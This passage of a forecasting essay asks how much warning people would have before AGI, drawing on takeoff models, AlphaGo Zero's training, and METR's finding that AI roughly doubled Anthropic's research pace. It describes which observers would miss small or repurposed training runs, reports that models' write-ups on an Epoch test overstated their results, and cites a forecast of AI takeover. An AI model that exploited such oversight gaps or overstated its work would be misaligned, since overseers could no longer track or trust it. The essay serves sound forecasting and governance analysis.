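Byrnes doubts that this would work. He gives the example of a woman with a device in her brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard other people say in the same situation. He thinks the device would get in the way of her understanding. Predicting what others will say is useful to her, but she doesn't have to say it herself. Greenblatt replied that the name doesn't matter as long as data from people helps the system improve gradually through the human range.

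Developers would certainly try such combinations, because they have the text, the models and a strong commercial motive. A combination that worked would probably be the clearest early warning. If they all failed, as Byrnes expects, outsiders would see only disappointing experiments.

Another commenter used evolution to argue for gradual progress. Natural selection keeps changes that help straight away, so if the brain's algorithm contains, say, 20 important innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared. An AI with half of them should then be useful too. But engineers may not find the innovations in the order evolution did. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have no working engine until the last piece is in place, even though simpler engines came before it.

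### How long would the improvements take?

Greenblatt's obstacle can be put into numbers. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for language models, a factor of 1,000 takes

ln 1,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, disputes that such estimates describe the learning algorithm itself. One of his examples is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

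| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Code better suited to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Byrnes made up this split, rather than measuring it, to check that his account was plausible. If it is roughly right, only a factor of about 12 came from the algorithm and the code. He also estimates that, apart from the transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) and one correction to how developers set model size, better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.

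He concludes that researchers usually get close to the best they can do with a method quite quickly. If so, a brain-like algorithm would also soon become efficient, especially since short, cheap runs would let researchers test ideas faster.

But slow gains could also mean that improvements are hard to find. Byrnes thinks that tidying up a crude early program might make it 20 times as efficient. That would leave a factor of 50 out of Greenblatt's 1,000, which would take about 15 years to close at 30% a year. We can't tell from the history of language models which interpretation is right, because nobody knows how far the models are from the most efficient version possible. Byrnes says the comparison isn't strong evidence either way.

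### AlphaGo Zero's 25 hours

Greenblatt and Byrnes both drew on the game of Go, where a program called AlphaGo Zero started from random play and surpassed every human in days. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, plot its strength in Elo, a rating system in which a gap of *d* points gives the stronger player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

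A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. From AlphaGo Zero's training curve, Greenblatt read that between hours 15 and 40 its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best human. By the Elo formula, the later version would lose to the earlier one about once in 10,000 games.

Byrnes expects a brain-like system to take perhaps two weeks to train. If we stretch AlphaGo Zero's first 40 hours to 14 days, the climb from 2,400 to 4,000 takes

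(40 − 15) / 40 × 14 = 8.75 days

or about nine days. It would begin on the sixth day, and everything before that would look like the play of a weaker amateur. The run actually lasted 72 hours, and if we stretch all of it to 14 days, the climb takes only about five.

This illustrates how quickly one run can cross the human range, but it isn't a forecast. The two weeks are a guess about an algorithm that nobody has. Go has a single score, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. General intelligence has neither advantage, and different abilities could pass human level months apart. The starting point matters too, since a system that matched the 1,000th best person at most kinds of work would already have alarmed people.

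Greenblatt adds that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, partly because engineers shrink the updates as training goes on. DeepMind also trained a larger version for 40 days, which seems to have needed more computation than the smaller one to reach the same ratings.

The field as a whole moved far more slowly. Go programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Chess programs took about 49 years, AI Impacts estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* describes similarly gradual progress in translation and driving, though AI crossed the range of human ability faster in some easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic.

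The 30 years include the search for a good method, while the 25 hours cover only training with a finished one. People who followed computer Go could see for decades that programs were improving, but they couldn't tell from this which training run would be decisive.

DeepMind's own programs fall in between. Its first AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, five months later. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that each version needed less hardware to play than the one before. The first used 176 graphics chips that could draw more than 40,000 watts, the second used 48 of Google's own AI chips and about 10,000 watts, and AlphaGo Zero used four of those chips. Part of the reduction came from better hardware, but the sequence fits Greenblatt's prediction that a new method first works on a large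 system and later on smaller ones.

Byrnes accepts a loose analogy in which today's language models correspond to the older Go programs and a new learning algorithm corresponds to AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that the older programs already played well, so the analogy implies that language models will do a large share of human work before the new algorithm overtakes them.

Greenblatt also used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much extra computation it takes to get through the human range. He measured skill in standard deviations among human players and found a gain of two to four for each tenfold increase in computation. Getting from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, 7.5 above it, would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation.

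For more general systems near the level of top humans, he expects a gain of only about 1.2. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* bases this partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 after an effective increase in computation of 10 to 30 times. If that rate held over the same range, the increase would be

10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times

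Suppose Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP is enough to reach a skilled human level. Multiplying it by 38,000 gives about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or one and a half times what xAI used for Grok 4. The computers that trained Grok 3 could perform that much computation in about 200 days. So even at Greenblatt's slower rate, the climb could take less than a year because the large clusters already exist, though it would have to happen on one of them.

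### Far away, or only expensive?

Other writers start from the same fact, that machines need far more experience than people do, and come to very different conclusions about warning.

Bouchard (2025) argues in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* that general intelligence requires fast learning, which nobody knows how to build, and that AGI before the end of 2032 is therefore less than 0.1% likely. Even a professional who had played StarCraft II for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, while Bouchard gives AlphaStar's practice as 60,000 years, more than 2,500 times as much. With the lower estimate of 13,300 years, the ratio is still almost 600.

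Bouchard and Byrnes agree that scaling up language models won't produce AGI and that something fundamental is missing. But a gap in today's algorithms doesn't show how long it will take to find a better one. Bouchard sees no particular reason to expect the discovery soon, and even less to expect it suddenly. That is a fair reply to anyone sure that AGI is near, but it can't support odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. Part of his evidence was that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field, which their mathematical results in 2026 have since refuted.

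The time needed to find a new learning algorithm may depend on how much it must differ from current methods. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks on the way to current models: multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. If AGI needs an idea as big as deep learning, the wait could be long, but an idea on the scale of step-by-step reasoning might take only a few years, and developers could use the chips, code and staff they already have.

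In his June 2026 LessWrong essay, Samuel Knoche thinks that most of the gap in learning efficiency between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons. He argues that developers can largely close the rest with familiar methods such as world models, replaying old experience and synthetic data. Most of these methods use more computation to learn from less experience. Knoche therefore expects training an AGI to take at least 1,000 times the computation that the best gaming card can supply, so governments could still watch for it by monitoring computing power. He is much less confident that running a finished AGI would take that much.

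Byrnes replied that learning efficiency isn't his main reason for expecting computing requirements to be low. He relies on his view of what the brain computes, which Knoche's examples don't address. Existing world-model programs show that experience and computation can trade off in this way, but they are evidence about known methods rather than the undiscovered one Byrnes predicts.

A run at Knoche's lower limit wouldn't be very visible either, since a thousand gaming cards would fit in a small data centre and many companies and universities could afford them. Grok 3's training averaged about 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP a second, equivalent to 45,000 H100 chips at full speed. Byrnes's ten H100s are at the other extreme, and he calls a run of that size "all-but-impossible to track or govern". Whether computation gives a useful warning depends on where the first successful run falls between ten and 45,000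 chips.

### Who could see a run

| Observer | Could see | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The team training the system | Scores, saved copies and everything the system does | What the scores mean, if no similar system has ever succeeded |
| The company renting out the chips | How many chips the team uses, and for how long | Which algorithm they are running |
| A government monitoring data centres | Large buildings and their power use | A run on ten chips, or a new algorithm in an old building |
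| Other researchers | Published papers and small demonstrations | A private run |
| The public | Products | Everything before release |

A large data centre gives little warning if it already exists. Companies have built many for language models, and they could switch one to a brain-like algorithm without any change that a satellite or an electricity meter would detect. To notice the switch, a government would need to know what the chips were running.

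The training team is best placed to notice the system's capabilities rising, but it may not have long to do so. If the crucial rise took nine days, weekly tests would give the team one or two results during that time, and daily tests would give it about nine. If somebody saw a reason to, the team could also stop the run and examine a saved copy for as long as it liked.

Tests modelled on human education could underrate a system that learns skills in a different order from people. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones, and after 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of Go. Yet Silver and colleagues were surprised that it learned to read "ladders", a capturing sequence that people learn in their first lessons, only much later. A test that required a competent beginner to read ladders would have badly underrated it.

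Some kinds of training might give even less warning. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026) proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied datasets with very big updates. It predicts that such a network would perform poorly until near the end of training. Nobody has shown that this works at scale, but if it did, even a team that tested every day would see little progress until the last few days.

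The research before the training run might give outsiders the most warning. Byrnes thinks the new algorithm will grow out of small, openly published experiments. The important papers would be hard to pick out from the thousands that lead nowhere. Byrnes adds that researchers often describe this kind of work as making AI more "controllable" or "robust", so a regulator could mistake it for safety research.

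Raising the alarm could also shorten the time left. To convince others, a team might have to reveal how its system works, and Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train an ASI once the method was known. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes more generally that rival laboratories soon catch up when a breakthrough is easy to copy. A team that was far ahead and kept its algorithm secret could use its lead for careful testing, but Byrnes expects this to add months at best.

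## Warning time if AI keeps building on pretrained models

Byrnes gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as one example of a prize that nobody had managed to claim. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. In October, OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

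Language models match experts at some hard intellectual work even though they learn from far more text than any person takes in. It is therefore no longer plausible that a machine must learn as efficiently as people before it can do such work.

A weaker claim still holds: teaching a model each skill that lacks the advantages of mathematics may take hundreds of experts. Mathematics suits current models unusually well because they can train on a huge literature, a computer can check many of the answers, and a problem rarely requires months of learning on the job. General intelligence also covers work with none of these advantages.

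AI research is the skill that matters most for warning time. If models can do AI research despite learning inefficiently, they could look for a better learning algorithm themselves. Human-like learning would then arrive after AI had taken over the research.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used a model to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Automating 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year, so it is a reasonable place to start the warning period.

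The model measures progress in effective compute:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Making software twice as good increases effective compute as much as doubling the computation. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

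| Assumptions | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, with no help from AI | 8 |
| More detailed limits on investment, with no help from AI | 12 |
| The same limits, with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with different assumptions | 3 |

The simple estimate assumes that effective compute grows tenfold every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year, so it takes eight years to grow by a factor of 10,000. Help from AI cuts the more detailed estimate from twelve years to five. The time was less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

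The model assumes that ability rises smoothly with research effort, which builds in some warning. It leaves out data and the delay between developing an AI and using it. "Readily" means only that employers could profitably automate the work within a year if they made it a priority. AI could pass the 20% mark before employers automated the work, and anyone watching only economic statistics would miss it.

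### Does each new model have to start again?

Once AI can do all the research needed to improve AI, each improvement might speed up the next, even if the number of chips stays the same. The research organisation Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. One objection is that developers have to train each new model from scratch, which takes about three months for frontier models. If training can't get any shorter, neither can the time between generations.

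Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a growth model from economics in which better software does more research, but further improvements get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before.

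Davidson's median estimate was that software must double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/5), or 87%, as long as the previous one. If the first takes a month, all the doublings together take

1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … = 1 / (1 − 2^(−1/5)) ≈ 7.7 months

The calculation implies that software would become infinitely good after 7.7 months. Real software would reach some limit first, but the 7.7-month total is still useful for comparing scenarios.

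With retraining, progress can become twice as fast only if training runs also become half as long. Developers can halve training time with one extra doubling of software efficiency, which they use to train an equally good model with half the computation instead of training a better one. The pace of progress then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and the total time rises by about 20%, to 9.2 months.

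Retraining therefore slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it. The effect is larger if progress would otherwise be extremely fast. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would make the total time about 70% longer.

These figures assume that developers shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which a company has just trained the first AGI and algorithms are improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The company uses half of its computing power for research and half for continuous retraining. The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good.

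| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first AGI takes 100 days to train, retraining makes the intelligence explosion last roughly three times as long. Slow training could therefore give people many extra months, but mainly if full automation arrives suddenly.

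Davidson calls this a rough research note, and some of its figures disagree. For example, the text gives a 100-fold increase in effective training computation after 200 days, while the table gives 13-fold. A more important weakness is that the note assumes training with half the computation takes half the time. That assumption fails if much of the learning is serial, and Davidson acknowledges that retraining could then slow progress much more. But he also leaves out improvements that don't require retraining, such as ways to run a finished model with less computation, and these would speed up progress.

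Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a fuller model. They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Adding retraining barely changed these results.

Their median for *r* was only 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so they gave about a 40% chance that progress would not keep accelerating after an initial jump. They also used human learning to estimate how much software could improve. If the first AI that can automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, they estimate that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it was as efficient as human learning. So the inefficiency of current models is also a reason to think progress could continue for a long time.

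### Four ways data could slow progress

In a 2026 article, Forethought argues that a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating. The article covers four versions of the problem.

Current models might need millions of examples of each job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought replies that AIs doing research inside a data centre would first invent a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples. The AlphaZero algorithm can learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go, so an algorithm developed on digital tasks should also work on other jobs. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

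This reply depends on an algorithm that nobody has yet. Forethought expects some mixture of better training, learning in context, synthetic data and new paradigms to match human sample efficiency, but is unsure whether training from scratch will. Companies might also refuse to share data that gives them a competitive advantage. Forethought thinks most would eventually agree to share it, perhaps in exchange for an AI that works only for them. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

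Another problem is that AI has improved partly by training on ever more data, which can't continue. Forethought points out that better software means getting the same ability from less computation and data, and that researchers can reuse data across experiments.

However, some new algorithms help only in larger training runs. Forethought concedes that if progress would be half as fast without growth in training computation, *r* would also halve, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Halving Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of *r* would give 0.6, well below the 1 needed for acceleration, though they had already partly accounted for limited computation. Forethought attributes this slowdown to a shortage of computation rather than data, but it would still give people more time.

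Data quality could also become a problem, because developers now pay experts to write examples, and experts can't demonstrate work better than their own. Forethought replies that a model can produce better examples by thinking for longer, and that setting and checking a hard problem is often easier than solving it. It expects the loss of expert data to slow each step by about the same proportion. If AI would have taken four months to get somewhat beyond human level and one more to reach superintelligence, it might instead take six months and then one and a half, so the second step would still be faster than the first.

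This is probably right for mathematics, where software can check a proof that no person could have written. It is less convincing for business strategy or management, where checking may get harder as AI moves further beyond human ability. Each step could then lose more time to checking than the last, so progress might not accelerate.

Finally, AI might struggle to use its own inventions. Models know how transformers work because people have written millions of posts and programs about them, but nobody will have written about a design an AI has just invented. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". AI could write its own varied examples of the new technique, but this takes extra computation, and models often learn less well from synthetic text than from human writing.

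A reader commenting under the article points out what may be the argument's weakest step. Good researchers learn from a few experiments which ideas are promising, and they have to keep doing so as the field changes. If this requires human-level sample efficiency, an explosion can't start until models have it, even though they didn't need it for mathematics.

Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, but it thinks they could significantly delay the automation of AI research. That delay would be especially useful because people would still be doing much of the research and could decide whether to continue.

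### Can AI improve how AI learns?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent such a method.

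These results suggest that the models were still poor at finding new ways to learn. But the test covered only one method, and many human researchers would probably also fail to invent a particular breakthrough on demand.

AI can speed up research without inventing whole methods, for example by writing the code for experiments. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

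Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, report how much the estimate depends on the method:

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
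| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic may also have been progressing unusually slowly before then, which would make the later improvement look larger. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the speed-up.

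If the estimate is right, AI must have much more than doubled the amount of research work. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Suppose that computation and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If research output is proportional to

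√(research work × computation for experiments)

then research work must increase by a factor of 2² to 3², or four to nine. Since new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra puts the current figure at about ten. Anthropic's staff estimated 12 in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

METR's finding about how fast new models improve doesn't show that they need less experience. A company can make faster progress by running more experiments or preparing better data, even if its models learn as inefficiently as before.

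In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls the finding strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. Limited computing power for experiments could still cap progress at several times its current speed.

### Warning inside the company and outside it

The public can follow pretrained models through products, but a company can use a new model for months before outsiders hear of it. If progress is twice as fast as before, a three-month delay leaves the public behind by as much progress as used to take six months.

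The public evidence can also look quite different from the private evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Scores for unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much more likely.

Anthropic's public and private reports in 2026 differed on how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

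METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk but may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days later. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

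Even in November, the public saw only part of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and note where redactions affected them, but readers had to rely heavily on its judgement.

Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, and it raises a difficult problem, since the best evidence that research is accelerating may also show competitors how to accelerate their own. One solution is to show the evidence privately to people who can act on it. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should ask to see the full report.

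Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets if it observes AI doubling the pace of progress or expects it to. On November 10, it announced in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. A few days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's report that the company had probably already crossed it.

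### A waiting period set by law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly called for AI companies to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts those calls with METR's finding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training.

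The fixed wait would guarantee some time for testing even if models could learn everything they needed in a week. It would also set a minimum time between steps, even as progress accelerated. Retraining and data shortages make each step longer, but later steps can still get shorter.

Suppose a company builds four models in a row, taking 180, 90, 45 and 22.5 days, or about 338 days in total. Waiting 90 days after each of the first three raises the total to about 608 days. The wait makes up half of the time between finishing the first and second models, but four-fifths of the time between finishing the third and fourth. However quickly the company learned to build models, it would finish them at least 90 days apart.

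A company could still use its older model for research during the wait, or avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger". Regulators would need to know when a company started using a model internally. The tests would also miss anything a model learned afterwards.

Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". By that he means it would serve the leading companies' own interests.

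### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

METR's report led the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers.

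A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in April and May 2026 expected a much longer wait. The institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. (Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events.)

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
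| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Experts on the panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Superforecasters on the panel | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |

The difference in milestones probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The panel's milestone covers every occupation, so one difficult job could delay it, but it sets a lower standard within each occupation than the AI Futures Project's broadest milestone.

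The forecasters may disagree more about what happens once AI can do research. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would become three times as fast if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Their median estimates were only 20.5% and 18%, respectively.

The panel's answers also predate the mathematical results of October and November and METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several well-known forecasters have since changed their minds. Dwarkesh Patel, who had emphasised in June how much data models need, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who had made the general case for a gradual takeoff, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Both were responding to much the same evidence,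 so their forecasts don't independently confirm each other.

The AI Futures Project's estimates also depend heavily on one company. Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but many rely on METR's findings or Anthropic's own figures. If the hidden evidence is misleading, most of the estimates could be wrong at once.

The project's forecasts have erred in both directions, which is another reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was only about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Their more recent forecasts were too slow. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that in November AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times, the speed-up they now infer from METR's report.

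If a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027, people will have had at most 14 months of warning since METR's report. If ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is taken as the first sign, the warning is about five years, four of which have already passed.
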